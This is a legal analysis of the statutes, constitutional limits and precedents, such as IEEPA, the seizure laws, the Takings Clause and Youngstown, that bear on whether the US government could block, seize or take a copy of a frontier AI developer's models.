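To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have had little difficulty doing this. In 2025, Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026).

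IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. When property is blocked, the owner keeps title, but nobody may use or transfer it without permission. The Treasury Department runs most sanctions this way. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so in that respect IEEPA may be better suited than export control law to banning foreign access to models.

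The requirement of a foreign interest gives an American developer some protection. A foreign customer has an interest in its contract and a foreign investor in its shares, so the president could interfere with both. Those interests probably do not extend to the weights, which belong to the company.

IEEPA also exempts information and "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. The text of the 2018 act in the U.S. Code bars the Commerce Department from using that act to control items that IEEPA exempts in this way, although Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. A developer could therefore raise the exemption against either power, as Legion Legaltech did in its lawsuit. A model's answers look a lot like information, but the running model is harder to describe that way, and the government would argue that it is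 regulating a service.

The president can take title to property under IEEPA only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Even then, the property must belong to foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or the attack. An American developer does not fit that description, however many foreign shareholders it has.

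### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The vote was 6 to 3. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation, but Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports that all six justices in the majority agreed that the act's text does not cover tariffs.

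Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it has "no exception" for emergency statutes, and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him, according to Reason (2026). Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined a separate part of the opinion about IEEPA's wording, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) explains. The reasoning of three justices does not bind lower courts, though it shows how some conservative justices may react to a novel use of emergency power. Rozenshtein's earlier remark that the court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs therefore needs qualifying, and a developer in a case under the Defense Production Act can expect less help from the doctrine than that remark suggests.

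The ruling does not stop a president from freezing foreign assets or banning transactions, but it is now riskier for him to read a general verb in the statute as granting a power that Congress usually grants in plain terms. He would take that risk if he relied on "compel" to order a developer to hand over its weights. The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld orders under IEEPA that made banks transfer Iranian assets. But those assets belonged to Iran, while the weights would belong to an American company.

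### Blocking a model and obtaining one

With these powers the government can stop a developer from selling to foreigners, letting foreign staff work on a model, or deploying the model abroad. If the developer obeys, the model stays on the developer's servers and the government has no more access to it than before. The claim that the state could take control "anyway" is therefore fairly strong if control means blocking a release, but these powers are a poor way to obtain a working model.

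The nearest thing to an exception is a clause in the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department "inspect, search, detain, or seize" controlled items "in any form". That wording includes files, and the clause can be read as covering any controlled item, whether or not someone is about to export it illegally. A government lawyer could argue that the department may send a developer a letter making its weights a controlled item, then seize them. That reading would be strained, because Congress put the clause in a list of tools for enforcing export rules, and the department has nothing to enforce when a model is on a server in Virginia and nobody is trying to send it abroad. Even a lawful seizure would only let officials hold the file, because the clause does not mention using seized items.

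The department may also attach conditions to a license, which is a subtler route to control. It could offer to let a developer serve foreign customers if the developer first submits its models for testing, strengthens its safeguards or gives an agency early access. Some of these conditions would relate closely to the risk of exporting the model, but a demand for the weights would not, because giving the government a copy doesn't make foreign sales safer.

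### Can a threat to revenue buy cooperation?

A defender of the "anyway" argument can accept all of this and still argue that the threat of using these powers gives the government leverage, as with the Defense Production Act. The government could threaten to cut off a large part of the developer's income until the developer agreed to share the model. Emil Michael's warning to companies that do not "cooperate" is a threat of this kind.

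Export controls do give the government some leverage. It can send a letter with little effort, and Anthropic pulled its models within hours of receiving one, long before any court could decide whether using a model is an export. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses, although the 2018 act doesn't give it the power to demand a share of sales.

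A threat to restrict exports is more likely to work when the government asks for a small concession. A developer facing the loss of its foreign customers will probably agree to more testing or tighter safeguards, and perhaps to priority access for an agency. Handing over the weights is a much bigger concession, because the developer could not take them back if the government revoked its export license a month later. A developer might reasonably prefer to lose some revenue while it sues.

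The threat is also hard to sustain. Rozenshtein observed in June that the government, too, had reason to settle quickly, because a prolonged ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A developer can also reduce its exposure in advance by verifying its users' nationality, so that a ban on foreign access leaves its domestic business running.

In a crisis, officials might want a model within days, but a company losing revenue could take months to give in. If it did, officials would still depend on its engineers to set the model up and keep it running.

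## Can the US government legally seize an AI company or its models?

Seizure would be the most direct way for the government to get a frontier model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without a statute authorizing it, so a president who wanted to seize an AI developer would look for a statute that allowed it. Congress wrote the most likely candidates to cover factories, radio stations, land and inventions, and some fit an AI model better than others.

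| Law | When it applies | What the government may do | Weights, data centers or staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company fails to fill an order for the armed forces, even in peacetime | Take over and run its "plant, mine, or other facility" | Data centers plausibly, with any weights inside; not staff |
| Industrial mobilization, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | A company refuses an order during war or when war is imminent | Take over and run a plant that can make arms or military supplies | The same, but with a weaker case |
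| Communications Act, section 706, 47 U.S.C. 606 | War, a threat of war or, for radio only, another national emergency | Close, use or control communication facilities | Network connections; not weights or staff |
| Eminent domain and quick take, 40 U.S.C. 3113–3114 | Another law authorizes the acquisition | Take land, with title passing almost at once | Sites and buildings; not weights or staff |
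| Patent and copyright use, 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Any time | Use protected work and pay afterward | Methods, and a copy it already has; not staff |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 35 U.S.C. 181–188 | Publishing a patent application would harm national security | Order the inventor to keep the invention secret | Only what the application describes |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2011 onward | Information concerns nuclear weapons or materials | Forbid disclosure | Possibly weights that contain nuclear secrets, but without a handover |

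### Seizing a plant

The Selective Service Act clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3816*, is the broadest seizure power on the list because the president can use it in peacetime. He must first order articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. The company must give the order the priority he sets. If it refuses, delivers late or supplies the wrong quality, he may take "immediate possession" of its facility and have an agency run it. An executive who willfully refuses commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

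The president must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either house can pass a resolution against the order in that time. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house cannot veto executive action by itself, so a resolution might not bind the president, but the notice and the wait probably still apply. Officials could try to avoid the wait by placing a smaller order.

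A data center is a facility in the ordinary sense, so the government could reasonably argue that it can seize one. It would have more trouble showing that a model is an "article" or "material". In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law means physical things, not digital files. A court might read the word more broadly in a defense law. An order for weights on a physical drive would fit these terms better than an order for access over the internet, which looks like a service.

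The facility must also belong to the company that failed to fill the order, but developers rent much of their computing power. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the government seized Anthropic's own premises, it might get offices and laptops but few of the machines that run Claude. The government could send the order to the cloud company instead, because the clause covers a facility that is already "furnishing" the item. If the cloud company refused, the government could take the building and its disks, but it would still need the keys to any encrypted weights.

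The clause does not let the president conscript the staff, so engineers at a seized data center could resign. It is part of the military draft law, but the power to draft people lapsed in 1973.

The wartime provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4882* was long known as 10 U.S.C. 2538. It has no $25 million threshold, so the government could act faster. The text doesn't require Congress to declare war first, and a president would probably claim the right to decide when war is imminent. The section covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that can easily be converted to do so. A model that finds targets or writes cyberattacks could count as a necessary supply, but the section is about manufacturing, and few people would call running a model manufacturing.

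Another wartime law, in the 2011 edition of the US Code on Justia, lets the president "requisition and take over" any factory. The clause does not seem to require that a company first refuse an order, so the government could use it even against a company that cooperates. The government would still have to persuade a court that a data center is a factory.

### Networks, land and patents

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that Section 706 of the Communications Act, titled "War Powers of President", gives the president sweeping authority in wartime or a national emergency. But the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* is narrower for the networks that AI companies use. The president can use his powers over radio in an emergency short of war, and a Justice Department opinion concluded that he could "take over and control the radio stations of the country".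 To use his powers over wire communication, which includes internet cables, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

Once he had done so, he could cut a data center off from its users by closing its connection. He could also claim control of the data center as a communication facility, but data centers mostly do computing rather than communication. Like export controls, this power is much more useful for stopping a model than for obtaining one.

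Eminent domain is the government's general power to take private property for public use. An agency normally goes to court and pays a price that the court sets. Under a faster procedure called quick take, the agency gets title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its own estimate of the price, according to the U.S. Code, and the owner can dispute the amount later. Quick take covers land, and the law that created it, U.S. Congress' *An Act To expedite the construction of public buildings and works* (1931), applied to land, easements and rights of way. The government might therefore be able to take a data center's site and building this way, but probably not its servers, and certainly not a file such as a model's weights.

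The government can also use any patented invention without the owner's permission. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner can sue for compensation but cannot stop the use. The same rule covers contractors working for the government with its consent, so an agency could have one AI company use another's patented training method. The law doesn't help the agency obtain model weights, which developers protect mainly by keeping them secret.

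Section 1498 matters more if the government already has a copy of the model. When the government infringes a copyright, the section limits the owner to suing for money. If weights can be copyrighted, which is unsettled, a developer could not use its copyright to stop an agency from running a model stored on a government site. The developer might still have a claim under its contract or trade secret law, since the section does not mention trade secrets.

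### Secrecy laws

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention, and the applicant can claim compensation. The law poses little risk to a developer that has not applied for a patent. If a developer has applied for a patent on a training method, an order would cover the method described in the application but would not entitle the government to the model.

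The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" to include information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the law to restrict private work in this way.

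If a model could reliably design a nuclear weapon, the government might argue that its weights contain restricted data. It could then try to stop the developer from sharing them with anyone who lacked a clearance, which might include most of its own engineers. The developer would face strong pressure to move the weights to a secure site. But this argument would apply only to models that contain knowledge about nuclear weapons, and a developer could respond by removing that knowledge.

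### How presidents used seizure before 1952

Between 1917 and 1951, presidents took over private businesses dozens of times, mostly during the world wars and often to end or prevent strikes. This record is some evidence that the government would take over frontier AI in an emergency.

The largest seizure was of the railroads. In December 1917, with traffic badly congested, President Wilson took control of them under a 1916 law that let him take over transportation in wartime. Congress passed another law in March 1918 that based the owners' compensation on their average operating income over three earlier years. The government kept the railroads until March 1920. The 1916 law clearly authorized the seizure, and the railroads' existing employees kept the trains running.

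The retailer Montgomery Ward put up more resistance. In April 1944, after the company defied a federal labor board, soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. President Roosevelt ordered a second seizure that December, relying partly on a 1943 law that covered facilities used in manufacturing, production or mining. A federal judge ruled that the law did not cover a retailer. An appeals court disagreed, and the government returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide the case. An AI developer would make much the same argument, that a law about plants that make "articles" does not cover its business. The case also suggests that the government may achieve its aims in a seizure long before the courts finally decide whether the seizure was legal.

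Seizing a business did not guarantee that its workers would cooperate. Coal miners went on strike in 1943 and again in 1946 while the government held the mines. The government also usually wanted a seized business to keep producing the same goods, which takes less cooperation from staff than retraining a model would.

Much of the legal authority for seizure is also gone. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 lapsed after the Second World War, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953.

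### What the Constitution requires the government to pay

Even if a valid statute authorizes a seizure, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires that the property be taken for public use and that the government pay "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, and national defense would almost certainly qualify. Just compensation usually means the property's market value when the government takes it.

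The clause also protects intangible property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under it. The AI company xAI has since used this principle to challenge a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reports that a federal court denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, because the company had not shown that the law's high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. A developer resisting a demand for its weights would have a much stronger claim, because the weights themselves are the trade secret.

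The Takings Clause makes seizure expensive but does little to prevent it. Courts will generally not block an otherwise lawful taking if the owner can sue for compensation, so a developer that wins a claim under the clause normally gets money rather than its property back.

The government owes compensation for a temporary seizure too, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951). In 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike, and it held Pewee's for about five and a half months. The company's managers kept running the mine, so the government argued it had not really taken anything. The court disagreed and upheld an award of $2,241.46 for losses from extra pay that a federal board had ordered.

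The five justices in the majority disagreed on the general rule for how much the government should pay. Four thought that a government that takes over a business should bear its operating losses, as a private owner would. Justice Reed, who provided the fifth vote, would have limited this to losses caused by the government's own actions. The difference could amount to billions of dollars for an AI developer that was already losing money when the government took it over. On either view, if officials made the developer drop paying customers to serve the military, the government would probably owe it for the resulting losses.

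### What it would cost to take Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. Buying it outright at that price would cost about 175 times what the federal government had committed to all its recent equity stakes by February 2026, which was about $10 billion according to a think-tank estimate in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government would then have to keep paying for computing power to keep the models running.

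The price of a takeover can change quickly. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price and $2.01 trillion when trading opened. A crash would make one much cheaper. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the government should take over both companies if investors abandon them.

The government would owe far less for a temporary seizure because it would be paying rent. If a court set the rent at 8 percent of Anthropic's value per year, the company would receive $140 billion for a full year or $35 billion for three months, plus compensation for any lasting damage to the business. Three months' rent would still be a huge sum, but it would be 2 percent of the cost of buying the company.

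Taking a copy of the weights could cost the government even less. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, and a developer whose model has been copied can go on selling access to it. If the government used its copy only for its own work, the loss might be close to the license fee the government would otherwise have paid. The developer could claim much more if the copy leaked or a competitor got it, because a trade secret loses its value once others know it. These losses would be hard to estimate, since developers rarely sell the weights of their best closed models.

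A president would also find a permanent purchase harder to arrange alone because the money is due sooner. To use quick take, an agency must deposit the estimated price at the start, and only Congress could provide more than a trillion dollars. After a temporary seizure or a forced copy, the developer might wait years for a court award, which the government could pay from a standing fund for judgments. Compensation is therefore a serious obstacle to nationalizing a leading developer, but a much weaker one to taking a copy of its model.

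### Buying shares instead

The government can also persuade a company to hand over shares instead of seizing it. The second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News. When *TIME* asked Trump about nationalizing AI labs, he flatly said no, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. But he said "I might" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent, while Anthropic had held no such talks as of July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

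Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies as a one-time tax. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this would violate the Takings Clause, because it would be a confiscation even if it were called a tax. Buying half of Anthropic at its first closing price would cost about $875 billion. Somin thinks Trump's method of using subsidies and regulatory pressure is also open to legal challenge, but "less obviously unconstitutional".

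The government's largest stake is in Intel. Trump announced it in August 2025, days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government bought 9.9 percent of the company with money that Congress had provided to support chipmaking. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* finds that the law that provided that money neither authorizes nor forbids buying shares. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt an amendment that would have required the government to take equity or warrants (rights to buy shares) from the chipmakers it funded.

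Another obstacle is a 1945 law on government corporations, which requires an agency to get specific authorization from Congress before acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency". The administration can answer that it holds only a minority of Intel's shares and does not use the company as an arm of government. That answer would be less convincing if it bought a controlling stake in an AI developer. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its equity purchases and that its likely justifications fail.

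A court may never consider these doubts. According to Lawfare, a company that has agreed to give up shares is unlikely to sue, and a rival or shareholder who did would face procedural hurdles. The company's consent therefore helps the government, even if it was given under pressure.

The Intel deal did not give the government a board seat. The government got more control over U.S. Steel without buying any ordinary shares. In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, it received a "golden share". The share has no economic value, but it lets the government appoint one director and veto decisions such as closing existing plants, moving jobs abroad or cutting a promised $11 billion investment. Within months, the administration used the veto to stop U.S. Steel from closing its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois.

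*Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the government's golden share in U.S. Steel is lawful. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets a government committee review foreign purchases of American companies and impose conditions that protect national security. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a purchase threatens security, but they can hear some constitutional challenges to the process and the terms.

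Section 721 gives the government less leverage over AI developers because it requires a foreign investor. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joined a private sale of Anthropic shares in 2026, but the committee normally can't review a small holding unless it comes with control, a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. If a developer has no such investor, the government would have to negotiate for a golden share, perhaps in return for a contract, a license or help with security.

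A golden share in an AI developer could include vetoes over releasing a model, moving its weights abroad or selling the company. The government would gain lasting influence while spending little, and it would not have to show that a data center counts as a factory. But the rights in the U.S. Steel deal mostly let the government prevent changes, and similar rights over a developer would not give it a copy of the weights or let it direct research.

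## What did the 1952 steel seizure ruling decide, and would it protect an AI developer?

A president without a statute to rely on may claim inherent power, meaning authority that comes from the Constitution. The leading case on that claim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. The court held, by six votes to three, that Truman needed authority from Congress and did not have it. An AI developer could use the ruling to fight a similar seizure, but Congress could remove that protection by passing a law authorizing such seizures.

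### The dispute and the seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies were making large wartime profits, and their workers had not had a raise since 1950. Korman's history *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that the steelworkers' union asked for 35 cents more an hour and planned to strike when its contract expired on December 31. Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, and the union agreed to wait. In March 1952 the board proposed 26 cents. The union would accept this, but the companies refused unless the government let them raise steel prices by $12 a ton. The government thought they could afford the raise, since their profits had grown from about $11 a ton in the late 1940s to over $19, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*.

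The union called a strike for April 9. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have asked a court to delay it for 80 days, but he had vetoed that act and never seriously considered using it. The Selective Service Act let him seize plants that failed to fill military orders, but the Truman Library notes that the steel companies were not behind on theirs. He could also have asked for a new law, but he thought Congress would act too slowly. Late on April 8 he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills.

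The seizure changed little inside the mills. Sawyer named each company's president as its operating manager for the United States, under his supervision, and the existing managers stayed in their jobs. The companies could keep paying dividends. The government kept a separate set of books and expected the mills to fly the American flag. The union called off the strike, and the companies obeyed under protest while they sued.

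A president could seize an AI developer in the same way and gain legal possession of the company, but its staff would still hold the passwords and run the models.

### Eight weeks in court

Less than an hour after Truman announced the seizure, lawyers for two of the companies were at a federal judge's home to request a restraining order. Another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused it the next day. He was reluctant to nullify an act of the president, and he thought the threat of immediate harm to the companies was too remote.

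The case then went to Judge David Pine. Holmes Baldridge, the government's lawyer, told him that the courts had no power to restrain the president and that the only limits on presidential power in an emergency were elections and impeachment. Korman reports that the argument shocked nearly everyone in Truman's administration.

Pine's district court opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) rejected the government's case completely. The companies had sued Sawyer rather than Truman, and courts can order an official to stop acting unlawfully. The government cited seizures by earlier presidents, but Pine did not accept that repeating an unlawful act makes it lawful. He thought even a disastrous strike would be "less injurious to the public" than a ruling that recognized unlimited executive power.

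Pine ruled on April 29 and issued the injunction on April 30, but the court of appeals suspended it the same day by five votes to four. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case. It left the government in possession of the mills but barred it from raising wages while the case was pending. Union and company leaders were at the White House that day and had just agreed on a settlement in principle. After the news arrived, the companies stopped making concessions, because the government could no longer threaten to impose a raise.

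A judge in an AI case could make a similar order. Officials might stay in control of a data center while the case continued, but the judge could forbid them to copy the weights or change the model.

The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the seizure, on June 2. Truman returned the mills at once and the workers went on strike. He asked Congress for the power to seize the mills, and Congress refused. The strike lasted 53 days and ended on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

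### What the justices decided

In the U.S. Supreme Court's main opinion, Justice Hugo Black held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that any statute authorized the seizure. It had chosen not to use the Defense Production Act's requisition power, which has since expired, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black found that the Constitution did not authorize the seizure either. He held that the president's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Nor did his duty to see that the laws are carried out, because Truman was carrying out his own policy.

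The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. Black answered that earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the companies' losses would be hard to measure. An AI developer could therefore ask a court to stop a seizure that no statute authorized, instead of suing for compensation afterward.

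Justice Felix Frankfurter relied on what Congress had done before. He counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, each time with limits. While drafting the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress considered giving the president a general power to seize plants in strikes that endangered the nation, but decided against it. The House rejected one such amendment by more than three to one. Frankfurter thought Congress's refusal bound the president as firmly as a written ban in the act would have.

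Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, so only Congress can authorize one. His argument would be a stronger objection to taking over a whole AI company than to copying a model.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has probably had the most influence on later courts. He divided presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him must overcome "the strongest of presumptions".
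2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

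Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had passed three sets of laws on taking property or dealing with strikes, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson's vote was a surprise because as attorney general in 1941 he had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant.

The justices in the majority did not agree on the limits of presidential power. Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only Black and Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority to seize property. Justice Tom Clark thought the Constitution gives the president extensive power in a grave emergency, provided that he follows any procedure Congress has laid down for dealing with it. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president could do if an invasion were imminent. Frankfurter declined to say whether a president could lawfully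 order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He pointed out that nobody had contradicted the officials who swore that a strike would endanger the troops. Earlier presidents had acted first in emergencies and sought approval later. Lincoln, for example, seized railroad and telegraph lines without a statute, and Congress confirmed his power to do so months afterward. Truman had told Congress about the steel seizure the next morning and promised to accept its decision. Vinson also drew the opposite conclusion from Jackson about the seizure statutes. If Congress allowed seizures in less serious cases, he argued, it could hardly have meant to forbid one that was essential to national defense.

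A government lawyer defending an AI seizure would probably borrow from Vinson's dissent. If a foreign spy service were about to steal a model, the president might have hours to act, and he could claim that he was only preserving the situation until Congress could meet. That argument would be fairly good for an order to disconnect a data center or move the weights somewhere safer. It would be much weaker for an order letting an agency use the model, because protecting the model would not require using it.

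### How later courts have read the ruling

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' lawsuits against Iran, although no statute specifically authorized it. The agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran required him to suspend the lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. The court allowed the suspension because presidents had settled such claims for many years and Congress had accepted the practice. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that presidential acts fall along a spectrum and do not always fit neatly into one of Jackson's three categories.

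*Dames & Moore* is probably the most helpful precedent for a president who acts without clear authority, because it lets him argue that related statutes and long practice amount to congressional consent. An AI developer could answer that presidents have no comparable practice of taking software from American companies. The court also stressed that its decision was narrow, and the people whose lawsuits the president suspended could still take their claims to the tribunal.

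Other rulings have gone against presidents. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the court rejected President Bush's military commissions for terrorism suspects because they broke rules Congress had set, even though the country was fighting a war Congress had authorized. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that Bush could not order state courts to obey an international court's judgment that Congress had not made binding in American law.

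In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the president won even though he had defied a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports. The court held that only the president may decide which foreign governments to recognize. A president could claim a similar exclusive power over AI in wartime. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and supply the armed forces, so Jackson thought the president could not take property just because the military needed it.

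### Jackson's categories applied to AI

If the Pentagon placed a rated order under the Defense Production Act for priority access to a model that a developer already sells, *Youngstown* would give the developer almost no protection. Congress has authorized orders like this, and the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action.

But a rated order does not put everything the government wants into the first category. The law firm Jones Walker argues that forcing a company to change its product's safety architecture raises questions under *Youngstown*. If a court held that the act does not cover retraining, the president would need another source of power. He would also need one for any new order if Congress let the act's main powers lapse.

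An order to hand over model weights without a clear statute is harder to classify. The government would say that Congress has never addressed the subject, which would put the order in the zone of twilight. The developer would answer that Congress has legislated in great detail about taking property for defense. Congress has limited when the president may seize plants, and it let his general requisition power expire. Jackson treated laws of this kind as evidence that Congress had already decided when seizures were allowed.

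To defeat a seizure under the existing statutes, a developer would probably argue that they cover plants and goods but not computer files. That would let the government respond that Congress has provided no procedure for files, so on Clark's view the president may do what the emergency requires. The developer's best reply is that no seizure statute fitted the strike in 1952 either, and the court did not treat that as permission. But the steel companies could also cite Congress's refusal in 1947 to authorize such seizures, and Congress has not ruled out seizing model weights as clearly. A developer would probably win if officials just wanted its model, but the result would be much less certain if an attack were imminent.

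If Congress considered a power to seize frontier models and voted it down, the case would look more like *Youngstown*. Frankfurter would have treated the vote as a refusal that bound the president. Today's justices might give it less weight, since several of them look mainly at the text Congress enacted, and a bill can fail for many reasons. An explicit ban would protect developers better. Congress could put one in the annual defense bill, though the president could veto the bill. If the ban became law, he could lawfully seize a model only by showing that the Constitution gave him a power to do so that Congress could not limit.

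If Congress instead passed an act authorizing seizure, the president would be in Jackson's first category, and the developer would have to rely on other parts of the Constitution. It could demand compensation, or argue that a particular order violated its freedom of speech. It would have trouble arguing that Congress can never take a named person's information. In 1974 Congress ordered the government to keep former President Nixon's tapes and papers, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977. A court later decided that Nixon was entitled to payment, but the government kept the materials.

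### How much protection is the need for a statute?

*Youngstown* does not prevent the government from seizing a company if Congress agrees. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the ruling left private property as vulnerable to emergency powers as before and only settled which branch of government could seize it. That is mostly right, and it supports the claim that the state could gain control of frontier AI anyway. Congress can also act quickly. In 2022 it imposed a labor contract on the railroads four days after President Biden asked it to prevent a strike.

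A president might not need a new law to seize an AI developer. Truman lost partly because he did not use the procedures Congress had already given him, including the seizure clause in the Selective Service Act, as Justice Clark pointed out. A president who used the current version of that clause against an AI developer would be acting with Congress's authority, if a court agreed that the clause covers AI.

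The need for a statute is still a real obstacle. A bill would have to pass both houses, and in the Senate a minority can usually block a bill with fewer than 60 votes. Lawmakers can also attach conditions. The seizure laws Frankfurter listed were temporary or limited to particular emergencies, and they usually included detailed rules on compensation. An act on frontier AI could set an end date, require a judge's approval before anyone copied the weights, or forbid domestic surveillance with a seized model. A president who relied on inherent power would face no such conditions unless a court imposed them.

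### Would the courts defer?

Judges often defer to presidents on national security. The Supreme Court upheld the military's exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), and it upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries in 2018. It might also defer to a president who said that a private AI model had become a danger to the country.

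But Congress had passed laws supporting the president in both of those cases, so they are weak evidence of what judges would do if he acted without a statute. In *Youngstown* the court did not dispute that a steel strike would be an emergency. It still ruled against Truman, because an emergency did not give him a power that Congress had withheld.

The court that ruled against Truman was also unusually friendly to him. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed each of the nine justices, and Korman describes the court as normally reluctant to interfere with the executive on national security. Chief Justice Vinson had privately advised Truman before the seizure that the court would probably uphold it. Since those justices ruled against a president during a war, a court with weaker ties to the president could too.

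Politics may have made it easier for the justices to rule against Truman. The Korean War was unpopular, his influence was fading, and nearly every major newspaper condemned the seizure. Courts would find it harder to rule against a popular president who seized an AI company just after a devastating cyberattack. His evidence might also be classified, so the developer could struggle to rebut it. Courts can examine secret evidence in private, but a judge with no expertise in AI would still depend heavily on what officials said.

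### Suing in time

Courts do not review a seizure unless somebody sues. The steel companies had money, public support and some of the best lawyers in the country. An AI developer might have more to lose by suing, because it needs export licenses and may want government contracts. If it agreed to hand over a model to protect the rest of its business, the agreement would give officials a legal basis for holding the model, and a court would probably never apply *Youngstown*.

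Developers sometimes resist, as Anthropic did when it went to court against the Pentagon in 2026. Customers can sometimes sue too, as Legion Legaltech did over the export letter that cut off access to Anthropic's models. A customer would find it harder to challenge a seizure of the weights, which belong to the developer, but could complain about losing the service it had paid for.

A similar ruling might also come too late to protect an AI developer. The government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the companies won, but when it returned them the companies had lost little that money could not replace. Officials can copy a model's weights much faster than a court can hear a case, and a judge who later orders them to delete the copy may be unable to check that they kept no others.

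The developer could argue that this danger should make a judge act sooner. Holtzoff refused to intervene on the first day because he saw no immediate threat of serious harm. A developer could show such a threat if officials were about to copy its weights, and a judge could issue a temporary order within hours. But the developer's lawyers would have to know about the seizure beforehand. If armed agents arrived without warning, they might finish copying the weights before anyone reached a judge.

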